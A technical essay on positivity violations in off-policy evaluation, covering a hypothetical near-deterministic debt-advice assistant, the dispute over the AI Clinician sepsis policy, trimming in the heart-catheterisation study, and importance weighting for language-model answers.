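# Positivity Violations in the Logs of a Near-Deterministic Advisor

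## Why logs from an advisor that rarely varies cannot judge other advice

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would work. Hospitals, advertisers and streaming services use it because testing a new rule on patients or customers is expensive, can make their experience worse and, in medicine, can be unethical. The records are always incomplete because, as Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, once someone has taken one action, nobody can observe what the other would have led to.

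Statisticians can estimate a treatment's effect from records by comparing people in similar circumstances who received different treatments. This requires that similar people did receive different treatments, a condition called positivity, or overlap. In *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) state that, in medicine, treatment must vary among patients who are alike in the things that affect both treatment and outcome. An automated advisor can badly violate this condition if it almost always makes the same recommendation in a given situation, because its log then contains almost nothing about the consequences of any other recommendation.

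### The debt-advice example

In a hypothetical example, users ask an assistant whether to put spare money towards their credit-card debt (answer A) or into savings (answer B). The assistant gives answer A 99.9% of the time. Six months later, its operator records a 1 for each user who has missed no payments and a 0 for each user who has missed at least one. A grader, a model that scores advice, gives answer B the higher score. The operator wants to know how users would have fared if the assistant had always given answer B.

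The context, x, is all the information the assistant had when it answered: the question, the earlier conversation, and the user's balance and interest rate. The logging policy, π₀, is the rule, possibly random, that the deployed assistant used to choose its answers. The target policy, π, is the rule whose value the operator wants to estimate, here "always say B". Its value is the average outcome if it had answered every user. The propensity, π₀(a | x), is the probability that the logging policy gives answer a in context x. In the example, it is 0.999 for A and 0.001 for B in every context. Positivity holds if π₀(a | x) is above zero for every answer and context where π(a | x) is above zero. It therefore depends on both policies, so an assistant that never says B does not violate positivity if the target policy never says B either.

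Estimates from logs need two more assumptions. The first is that no unrecorded factor influences both which answer a user receives and how that user fares. This would fail if staff stepped in to recommend savings to callers who sounded worried. The second is that one user's advice doesn't change another user's outcome. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) expect this assumption to fail on social platforms with network effects.

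*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a 2026 study of well-being, notes that positivity is the only standard causal assumption that analysts can check directly against the data, but many don't check it. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a 2023 review, found that 54 of 79 studies didn't mention positivity, five only mentioned it, and 20 reported checking for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning a decision rule from experience, left out the causal assumptions more often than studies that used older statistical methods, even though gaps in old records do damage when a new treatment rule is learned from them.

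### Answers the advisor never gives and answers it gives too rarely

Suppose a filter blocks answer B for everyone with card debt. The propensity of B is then exactly zero for these users, so their logs will never contain a B answer, however many are collected. This is a structural violation of positivity. A practical violation occurs when the assistant could give B but has done so too rarely, for some kind of user, to learn from the results. Researchers also call structural violations "deterministic" or "theoretical" and practical violations "stochastic". A structural violation always causes a practical one, as *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) points out, because an answer with zero propensity never appears in any sample.

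Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, connect the distinction to two kinds of ignorance. Under a structural violation, the value of B is not identified, because the log would look the same whether B helped these users or harmed them. Under a practical violation, the value is identified in principle, but the estimate is unstable or impossible to compute from the sample. They also require every propensity to exceed some small fixed number, not just zero. Their example is penicillin for patients with a known penicillin allergy. Doctors make mistakes, so the probability isn't strictly zero, but nobody would want to base an estimate on those mistakes.

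A direct check on positivity can find a gap in the log, but the log alone may not show which kind of violation has occurred. Zivich and colleagues print a table of patients in which all fifteen members of one subgroup took the action under study. The table fits a population where nobody in that subgroup could have gone without the action, but it also fits one where 1% of the subgroup does. (At 1%, fifteen people would all have taken the action about 86% of the time.) Telling the two apart requires knowledge from outside the table. The operator of a software advisor is better off than an epidemiologist here if the system recorded its own propensities when it answered.

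In the debt example, answer B appears about 100 times in 100,000 logged conversations, but positivity has to hold within each context. A kind of user who makes up 1% of the log accounts for 1,000 conversations, which contain one B answer on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Collecting more logs helps, but Zivich and colleagues observe that it stops helping once the context includes a continuous quantity such as age. Card balances and interest rates have the same effect, because almost no two users match exactly.

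The usual remedy is a statistical model that pools similar users, but this adds the assumption that the model has the right form. Flexible machine learning does not remove the need for that assumption. When Zivich and colleagues considered a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) for the propensities in their table, a minimum group size of ten gave sensible values. With a minimum of five, the forest could give a propensity of zero, and the estimate then required dividing by zero.

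### Estimating the value of "always say B"

Inverse propensity scoring reweights the log so that it resembles one that the target policy might have produced:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here r is the outcome and w is the importance weight, the target policy's probability of the logged answer divided by its propensity. For "always say B", every A record has weight zero and every B record has weight 1/0.001 = 1,000, so each user who heard B counts as 1,000 users. If 80 of the 100 users who heard B missed no payment, the estimate is 1,000 × 80 / 100,000 = 0.80.

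That estimate is reasonable but noisy. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the variance of a single term as the average of (wr − V)², where V is the true value. Here, this is 0.001 × 1,000² × 0.8 − 0.8², or about 799. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.09, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. Most of this noise comes from the number of B answers, which varies by chance by about ten from one log to the next, rather than from anything to do with debt. With the same 80% success rate, a log with 110 B answers would give an estimate of 0.88, and one with 130 would give 1.04, which is not a possible share of users.

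The self-normalised form removes that part of the noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is the success rate among the users who heard B, 80 out of 100. Owen's approximate variance for it is the average of w²(r − V)², which is 160 here, and the standard error falls to 0.04. Because it is a ratio of two estimates, it has a small bias. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) describes this bias as typically shrinking in proportion to 1/n, though it can matter in small samples.

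Suppose 78% of the 99,900 users who heard A missed no payment. The standard error of that figure is about a tenth of a percentage point. B's apparent advantage is two points, but its standard error is four, so the operator can't tell from the log whether B is better or worse than A. Reducing the error to one point would take 1,600 B answers, or 1.6 million conversations at the present rate. Analysts can also lower the variance by clipping large weights at a maximum or by trimming contexts with extreme propensities, but both usually add some bias.

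The effective sample size puts the loss into one figure:

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted log. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reweighting samples from gravitational-wave observations, traces it to Kish in 1965, who used it to measure the precision lost through unequal weights. For the policy "always say B", it is (100 × 1,000)² / (100 × 1,000²) = 100. For a policy that says B only half the time, it is about 400, because the log already gives a precise estimate for the half of the answer that concerns A.

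The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends mainly on how far the target policy differs from the logging policy. Variety in the log is not enough by itself, and a narrow log can work if it concentrates on the actions the target policy would choose. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that used only the ten best. A thousand records from a logging policy that stuck to ten promising items gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from one that chose uniformly at random.

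The effective sample size can also overstate how reliable an estimate is. Elvira and colleagues point out that the usual formula never falls below 1, even when the estimator is worthless, and that it does not depend on the outcome in question. Because it uses only the weights, it would still be 100 if one user had received all hundred B answers. A very low value is still a clear warning. In one of Owen's examples, which estimates the chance that a software project overruns, 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the weight.

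The direct method does without weights. The analyst fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the context and the answer, and then averages its predictions for the answers that the target policy would give:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

If the model predicts that 70% of users would miss no payment after hearing B, the estimate is 0.70. It barely moves from one log to the next, and it is wrong by ten points if the truth is 0.80. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same prediction and uses whatever B answers exist to correct it:

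$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\left(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\right)$$

The model predicted 70 successes among the 100 users who heard B, but there were 80. The correction is 1,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.04.

Dudík, Langford and Li show in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) that this estimator's bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the outcome model and one in the propensities, so it is right on average if either is accurate. They tested it on nine public classification data sets by hiding the result of every label except one chosen at random, and repeated this 500 times for each data set. Inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, the doubly robust estimator varied less, and the direct method was much more biased. But each label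 was equally likely to be chosen and no data set had more than 26 labels, so no propensity was below 1/26. Their variance formula multiplies the model's squared error by (1 − p)/p, where p is the propensity, and this factor was at most 25 in their experiment but is 999 for answer B.

### What the estimators return when B is missing

If the assistant never said B, every weight is zero and inverse propensity scoring returns zero, whatever the true value is. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that, in general, the estimate falls short by exactly the expected outcome on the answers that the logging policy never gives, which they call blind spots.

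Whether an estimate of zero is good or bad depends on how the operator coded the outcome. With 1 for no missed payment and 0 otherwise, zero is the worst possible score. Had the operator used −1 for a missed payment and 0 for none, the same log would still give zero, which would then be a perfect score. Sachdeva and colleagues use a scale of this second kind in an example where software searches for the policy with the best estimate. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one puts at least 60% of its answers in blind spots. The search may then pick the bad policy even with infinite data.

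The self-normalised estimator becomes zero divided by zero, so its failure is obvious. The doubly robust estimator loses its correction term and reduces to the direct method, so both return the model's prediction for an answer whose results it has never seen. Their computed standard errors would be tiny, because the calculation doesn't depend on any B user's outcome. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) states that the model's error on the missing answers then determines the doubly robust estimator's bias.

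A partial gap is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant never gives B to the 30% of users with the highest interest rates and still gives it to the rest one time in a thousand. B would keep 80% of the ordinary users out of trouble but only 50% of the high-interest ones, so the true value of "always say B" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Inverse propensity scoring tends towards 0.56, because the missing users add nothing to the estimate, just as if B had failed for all of them. The self-normalised form tends towards 0.80, which would be correct only if B worked as well for the missing users as for the rest.

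This gap shows in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is close to 0.7 here. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how, when software optimises the self-normalised estimate without that safeguard, a policy can score higher by moving to or past the edge of the logged range, because this shrinks the denominator.

### Why a grader makes this worse

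Like the direct method's model, a grader takes a context and an answer and returns a number that the operator hopes tracks outcomes. The natural test is to compare its scores with what happened to users in the log. Dudík and colleagues warn that an outcome model fitted without regard to the target policy may be accurate mainly in regions that don't matter for that policy. With a near-deterministic advisor, nearly all the test data comes from such a region.

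Suppose the grader is correct on average about A and overrates B by 20 percentage points. Averaged over the log, its scores are too high by only 0.02 points, which is too small to notice, but its scores for an advisor that always says B are too high by the full 20. The grader's scores could still agree well with outcomes, because users with small balances and steady incomes miss fewer payments whatever anyone tells them. Even a grader that ignored the answer and looked only at the user's finances could predict outcomes well on a log where the answer hardly ever changes. Checking scores against logged outcomes can still expose a bad grader, since one that fails on A deserves little trust on B, but passing this test is weak evidence that a grader is right about B.

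Only the hundred B answers in the log test the grader where it disagrees with the assistant. With a standard error of four points, they would reveal a 20-point error but probably not a five-point one. Real advice also involves more than two options, and if those hundred records were spread evenly over fifty alternatives, each would have two.

Choosing answers by their scores adds another bias. Suppose ten alternatives are all exactly as good as the assistant's usual answer, and a grader scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten points. The alternative with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, so it will be overrated by about 15 points on average. A target policy built this way favors answers that the grader overrated, and these are answers that the assistant almost never gave.

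## Diagnosing weak overlap and the bias of trimming in two hospital data sets

In the debt-advice example, the assistant makes a single decision and the operator can look up every propensity. Hospital records are harder to use because doctors make many decisions about each patient, nobody records how likely each decision was, and the sickest patients nearly all receive similar treatment. Two well-known sets of intensive-care records show how analysts detect weak overlap, and what they lose when they drop or reduce the weight of the records that cause it.

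### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and practice varies widely. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing policy, which they called the AI Clinician, from past records.

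They developed the policy on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. They divided as much as 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort each step into one of 750 patient states. At every step the policy chooses one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Each stay scores 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

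They estimated the policy's value with self-normalised importance weights, using propensities estimated from the doctors' past choices. They built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. In the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

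Testing on separate hospitals guards against choosing a version out of 500 that only looked good by luck, but it doesn't solve weak overlap. If doctors everywhere avoid a treatment, adding more hospitals won't provide examples of it.

### Weights over a sequence of decisions

When a record contains several decisions, its importance weight is the product of the weights for each one:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

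If the target policy always recommends a single action, a stay's importance weight falls to zero the first time the doctors do anything else. Suppose doctors take the recommended action 80% of the time, independently at each step. Over 13 steps, about 5.5% of stays will match the policy throughout. If they take it half the time, only about one stay in 8,000 will match, and that stay will have a weight of about 8,000.

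Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted the matching patients in the Boston database. They tested their own policy rather than the published AI Clinician, but its design was similar, with 750 states, 25 actions and four-hour steps, and three of the AI Clinician's creators worked on the paper. Across 50 random splits of the data, an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients in each test set had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general.

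Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state would have matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of six steps. These figures include every patient with nonzero weight, so Kish's effective sample size must be the same or lower.

With so few patients, the estimates were poor. Estimators that did not self-normalise gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A direct, model-based estimate was far more stable, but it put the learned policy's value at about 70. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that even a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 50 for stays of average length, because their scoring discounted later rewards.

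Komorowski and colleagues had anticipated the problem of zero weights. For the evaluation, they let their policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but some still have very little weight. If the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 actions, each has a probability of about 0.0004. A patient whose doctors departed from the recommendation once then has about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient whose doctors followed it, assuming doctors chose the two actions equally often.

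The same arithmetic applies to a conversation with an assistant. Suppose the assistant gives its usual kind of answer 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time at each of five turns. Out of 100,000 conversations, about one will contain the alternative at every turn, with a weight of 100,000. If the target policy requires the alternative at only one turn and otherwise copies the assistant's own probabilities, about 10,000 conversations are usable, each with a weight of 10. This is why Gottesman and colleagues advise analysts to evaluate policies close to current practice, and ones that spread their choices over several actions.

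Shorter steps make the problem worse. With 90% agreement at each step, 25% of stays would match throughout thirteen four-hour steps, but only 0.4% would match throughout the 52 one-hour steps that cover the same time. Yet longer steps hide what happens within them. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, so the record shows a vasopressor given to someone whose average pressure was normal. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) was still examining the choice of step length seven years later.

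### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that, oddly, the original results gave a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors a higher estimated value than the doctors' actual treatment in most of the 500 versions.

Jeter and colleagues attributed the policy's high score to the weights. Some patients die despite the best available care. Those deaths lower the doctors' score but barely affect the score of a policy that would have treated the patients differently, because its weights for them are close to zero. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases. Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure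 stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this was a different model, fitted to a fraction of the data, and that a single patient proves little. They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy rests on the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefits in the same way, since it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. They also said they had restricted the policy to actions doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action.

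They were right about the attempted reproduction, but their other points don't answer much of the objection. The AI policy's higher vasopressor doses show that it doesn't score well by withholding drugs from everyone, but its score could still come from a small, unusual group of patients. The 5% figure applies to a single decision, and three successive decisions that doctors each make 5% of the time occur together in about one stay in 8,000. Reporting how many patients accounted for the AI policy's weight and how ill they were, as Gottesman and colleagues did for their own policy, would settle the matter.

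Gottesman and colleagues had also found that a no-treatment policy appeared to beat every alternative under a self-normalised estimator similar to the one used for the AI Clinician. The estimator gave weight only to untreated patients, who were less ill to begin with. The self-normalised estimate goes wrong in the same way when the debt-advice log contains no B answers for high-interest users.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They got curves of the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were also small compared with the largest doses doctors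 gave, so a large gap mostly identified a very sick patient.

Neither side thought the AI Clinician was ready to treat patients, and its creators called for prospective trials. Later papers handled the evaluation problem differently. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) proposed another sepsis policy but did not use off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score so well. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, based its tool on the AI Clinician and cited a possible fall in mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

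### Four checks, in the order an analyst would run them

The simplest check is a histogram, for each kind of context, of the propensity of the action that the target policy would take. Variety among other actions doesn't help. In the debt-advice log, this propensity is 0.001 for every user. A single histogram for the whole log can hide a small group at zero. Even separate histograms for each context show only one decision at a time, so they don't show how quickly the weights multiply over a series of decisions.

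With hospital data, the histogram also depends on how the analyst describes the patients. Gottesman and colleagues grouped them into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. *Testing limited overlap* offers a formal test that allows for error in the estimated propensities, but the test can't determine which patient characteristics belong in the model.

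Tamano cites D'Amour and colleagues (2021) for the finding that overlap can deteriorate rapidly as the number of variables grows. For example, suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, and a certain trait occurs in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. Based on that trait alone, every patient's propensity is 0.6 or 0.4. With twenty such traits, independent of one another within each group, about 44% of patients have a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9. With a hundred traits, about 94% do.

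Leaving traits out would make the histogram show more overlap, but it would bias the estimate if those traits affected both treatment and survival. Tamano's method, DOLCE, tries to avoid this choice by computing weights from an earlier context instead of the current one. For example, an assistant might never recommend savings to people with a high balance today, yet have recommended savings to some people who had a high balance last month. The method keeps today's balance in the outcome model, but it requires that the model's error not vary with today's balance among users with the same earlier balance and advice.

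The next check is the largest weight's share of the total, which shows whether one record dominates the estimate. If only 25 patients have any weight, at least one must carry 4% or more. In the debt-advice log, the estimate depends on only a hundred B users out of 100,000 people, but the largest share looks harmless because each of them carries just 1%.

The effective sample size can show that an estimate depends mainly on a few people, but not who they are. An analyst who saw only the effective sample size of 25 in the sepsis data wouldn't know that those patients had unusually short stays. Comparing the weighted records with the full log on a few characteristics, such as length of stay, takes little work and would reveal the difference.

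*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested how well the effective sample size predicts bad estimates. Its benchmark covers rules that treat a fixed share of people, those with the highest scores, and compares estimates with known or experimentally measured values. When a setting where inverse propensity scoring failed was paired with one where it worked, the effective sample size was lower in the failing setting 85% of the time. On two further families of simulated data, the figures were 83% and 91%.

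That result came from comparing different logs. Operators usually need to rank several candidate policies within a single log, and the effective sample size was poor at this. A threshold that worked on one data set also didn't work on another.

The results also depended on good propensities. When Li replaced the true propensities with estimates, the failure rate of inverse propensity scoring rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimator hardly changed. With a poor propensity model, a lower effective sample size no longer signalled failure, and the failing setting had the lower value only 5% of the time. A model that predicts roughly the same propensity for everyone can make the effective sample size misleadingly high, because it gives nearly equal weights whatever the real overlap. An advisor that records its own propensities avoids this problem, but the effective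 sample size fails in another way when the logged actions are free text.

Li's logs were artificial, and no propensity was below 0.02, so no weight exceeded 50. The benchmark therefore can't show how the check performs with weights of 1,000.

The most laborious check is the parametric bootstrap, which Petersen and colleagues proposed to estimate the bias itself. The analyst fits one model of outcomes and another of propensities and treats both as true, so the target policy's value under them is known exactly. The analyst then simulates many logs of the original size, applies the estimator to each, and compares the average estimate with the known value. If the two differ a lot, overlap is probably too weak for that estimator.

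If they agree, the estimator may still be wrong, because the simulation repeats the models' mistakes. Take the earlier case of an assistant that never gives answer B to high-interest users, where the true value is 0.71 and the self-normalised estimate tends towards 0.80. An outcome model fitted to data on B from only the other users might predict 0.80 for everyone. The simulated truth and the estimate would then both be 0.80, and the bootstrap would show no bias even though the real error is nine points.

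Plain inverse propensity scoring would visibly fail the same test, with an average estimate of 0.56 against a simulated truth of 0.80. But if the propensity model smooths over the gap and gives high-interest users a small chance of hearing B, the simulated logs will include B answers that the real assistant could not have given, and the test would no longer reveal even this failure.

### Trimming and the catheterisation study

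Once these checks have found a problem, analysts often drop the contexts that cause it. A standard example involves right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube through a vein into the heart to measure pressures there. In *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care* (1996), Connors and colleagues studied 5,735 critically ill adults at five US teaching hospitals between 1989 and 1994. They compared patients who had the procedure within 24 hours of entering intensive care with patients who didn't, using estimated propensities to make the groups comparable.

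The catheterised patients survived for a shorter time. According to Love's (2025) summary in *Propensity Scores and the Right Heart Catheterization Data*, an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be fairly strong to account for this difference in survival. *Nonparametric and Cox-based estimation of average treatment effects in competing risks* reports 3,722 deaths during follow-up, so outcomes were plentiful. But such data can lack comparable patients wherever someone's condition made the decision whether to catheterise almost automatic.

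Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, give a simple rule for these cases, with heart catheterisation as an application: discard everyone whose estimated propensity lies outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule comes from minimising variance. If outcomes are equally variable for all patients, the smallest achievable variance of the estimated effect for n patients is approximately

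$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i,\qquad k_i=\frac{1}{e_i(1-e_i)}$$

The variance of the estimated treatment effect is (σ²/n²) Σ k, where σ² is the variance of the outcome, n is the number of patients included, and k = 1/(e(1 − e)) for a patient whose propensity for treatment is e. Adding a patient increases both n² and the sum, so the variance falls only if the new patient's k is less than about twice the average k of the patients already included. A patient's k is 4 at a propensity of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01. If propensities are spread evenly between zero and one, adding a patient stops reducing the variance when the propensity falls to almost exactly 0.1. Crump and colleagues found that this cutoff is close to the best one for a wide range of other distributions.

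Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with a propensity of 0.5 and half with a propensity of 0.02. Dropping the second group reduces the variance by about 70%, even though it halves the sample.

*Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, applied the rule to a well-known study of a job-training programme, in which most of the comparison group had little in common with the participants. The rule kept only 312 of the 2,675 people. The variance became 160,000 times smaller, mainly because the average effect for the full group had been practically impossible to estimate. Economists who use these data usually want the effect on the participants alone, and the variance after trimming was 60% lower than the variance of that estimate.

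Trimming isn't guaranteed to increase precision when an analyst uses another criterion or a more complicated model. *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences* simulated data from 150 schools, 80% of which had practical violations. For one of the two quantities of interest, trimming raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value from 74% to 91%, but it also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 3.1 to 5.1.

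Trimming also changes the question, as the title of the 2006 paper indicates. In the catheterisation data, the trimmed estimate describes patients whose doctors might reasonably have decided either way. Suppose the procedure lowers survival by five percentage points among these patients, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 15 points among the rest. The average effect across all patients is a loss of one point, but the trimmed estimate is a loss of five. That estimate is correct for the patients who remain but would mislead anyone who applied it to the whole intensive-care unit.

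Crump and colleagues defend the change on several grounds. A precise answer for some patients is useful if the question is whether a treatment harms anybody. Analysts can tell from the records who belongs to the trimmed group. The rule also ignores outcomes, so nobody can use it to select a group that gives a preferred result.

In medicine there is a further argument, since guidance matters most for patients whose doctors are divided. This argument applies less well to an automated advisor, whose answers may vary for some users because of word sampling or a partial rollout, even when the best option for those users is clear. Analysts who want to study the effect on everyone can report a range of possible effects, as Bhattacharya, Shaikh and Vytlacil did for the same procedure in *Treatment Effect Bounds* (2005).

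Overlap weighting is a gentler form of trimming that needs no arbitrary cutoff and excludes no patient entirely. Crump and colleagues show that, under the same assumption about outcomes, the most precise weighted average counts each patient in proportion to e(1 − e), where e is the propensity. A patient with a propensity of 0.5 counts for 0.25, one at 0.1 for 0.09, and one at 0.01 for about 0.01. Multiplying by the usual inverse propensity weight gives each treated patient a weight of 1 − e and each untreated patient a weight of e, so no weight can exceed one. The resulting population is harder to describe to a doctor, though, because patients belong to it to different degrees.

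### Clipping the weights in the debt-advice log

Clipping, unlike trimming, keeps every record. In the original debt-advice log, capping the B users' weights of 1,000 at 50 reduces the plain estimate from 0.80 to 50 × 80 / 100,000 = 0.04. Self-normalising returns the estimate to 80 out of 100, because the cap shrinks the total weight and the weighted successes by the same factor.

The repair works because all the B users had the same weight. Suppose instead that there are 50,000 users with low interest rates and 50,000 with high ones, and that the assistant recommends savings (B) to 20% of the first group and 0.1% of the second. The log then contains 10,000 low-interest B users, each with a weight of 5, and 50 high-interest B users, each with a weight of 1,000. B would keep 80% of the first group and 50% of the second out of trouble, so the true value of "always say B" is 0.65. The cap of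 50 affects only the high-interest users.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | High-interest users' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised, no cap | 0.65 | 0.037 | 50% |
| Plain, cap of 50 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 4.8% |
| Self-normalised, cap of 50 | 0.79 | 0.005 | 4.8% |
| Trimmed at 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Overlap weights | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.6% |

After clipping, the self-normalised estimate has a narrow 95% interval, from about 0.77 to 0.80, that excludes the true value. Half the users have high interest rates, but they now carry less than 5% of the weight. The cap also raises the effective sample size from about 200 to 7,350, so an analyst who computes it only after clipping will think the estimate is more reliable than it is. Overlap checks should therefore use the original weights.

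Trimming and overlap weighting give nearly the same estimate as clipping with self-normalisation, and both are accurate for the population they describe, which is almost entirely low-interest users. An operator who reports 0.80 as the value of "always say B" for all users is off by 15 points with any of the three methods.

In the original log, every user has a propensity of 0.001 for B, so trimming at 0.1 deletes all 100,000 records. Overlap weighting leaves the mix of users unchanged, because every context has the same propensity, and its estimate for B still comes from the same hundred people.

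## Importance weights for free text, tested on Chatbot Arena prompts

The sepsis policies chose among 25 dose combinations, so the same combination could appear many times in the records. Systems that write text have many more possible answers, and some always give the same answer to the same input. Commercial translation services, for example, usually show only the translation with the highest probability under their model, so every other translation has a propensity of zero.

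*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) tested whether deterministic logs can train a better translator. Since the propensities are all 1, the obvious objective is the average of each logged translation's quality score multiplied by the probability that the new system gives to that translation. But training can maximise this average by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, however bad it was.

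Control variates, extra quantities that analysts use to cancel noise, also help here. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that one of them, the self-normalising denominator, removes this flaw but leaves another. Suppose three logged translations scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The self-normalised objective is a weighted average of these scores, so it peaks at 0.9 when the new system gives the other two translations no probability, even though the one that scored 0.8 was good. The doubly robust estimator adds a model that predicts the score of every possible translation, which lets training favour good translations that the log doesn't contain.

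In simulations that derived the scores from human reference translations, the best method raised BLEU (a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference) by 2.0 points for German to English and 1.1 for French to English. Tuning a system on the references themselves raised it by 2.8 points for both.

To evaluate a system, though, Lawrence and colleagues set aside 10,000 randomly sampled translations. Even with these, self-normalised weighting overestimated performance by 4.0 points for German and underestimated it by 7.8 for French. The doubly robust estimator overestimated it by 8.0 points for German and 6.6 for French, and a tuned version overestimated it by 6.1 and 1.0. Five of these six errors were larger than the best system's 2.8-point gain.

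### Five policies and thirteen estimators

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran a larger test with language models. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute all the necessary probabilities.

The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with a standard instruction to be helpful. Four target policies answered the same prompts:

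- a clone, with the same model and instruction but a different random seed
- the same model with an instruction to pick the reply that would most improve the user's life
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the standard instruction
- an unhelpful policy, with an instruction to confuse and mislead the user

A cheap grader, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, also scored every answer. Landesberg and Narayan call GPT-5 the "oracle" and treat its average score for each policy as that policy's true value. They rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1 and gave most of the estimators only some of them.

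They compared 13 estimators on 500 to about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 scores for 5% to 100% of the answers. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 16,250 runs. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate variety. This log therefore had much more variation than one from a near-deterministic advisor, so importance weighting should have been more likely to work.

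### The probability of a whole answer

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The propensity of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

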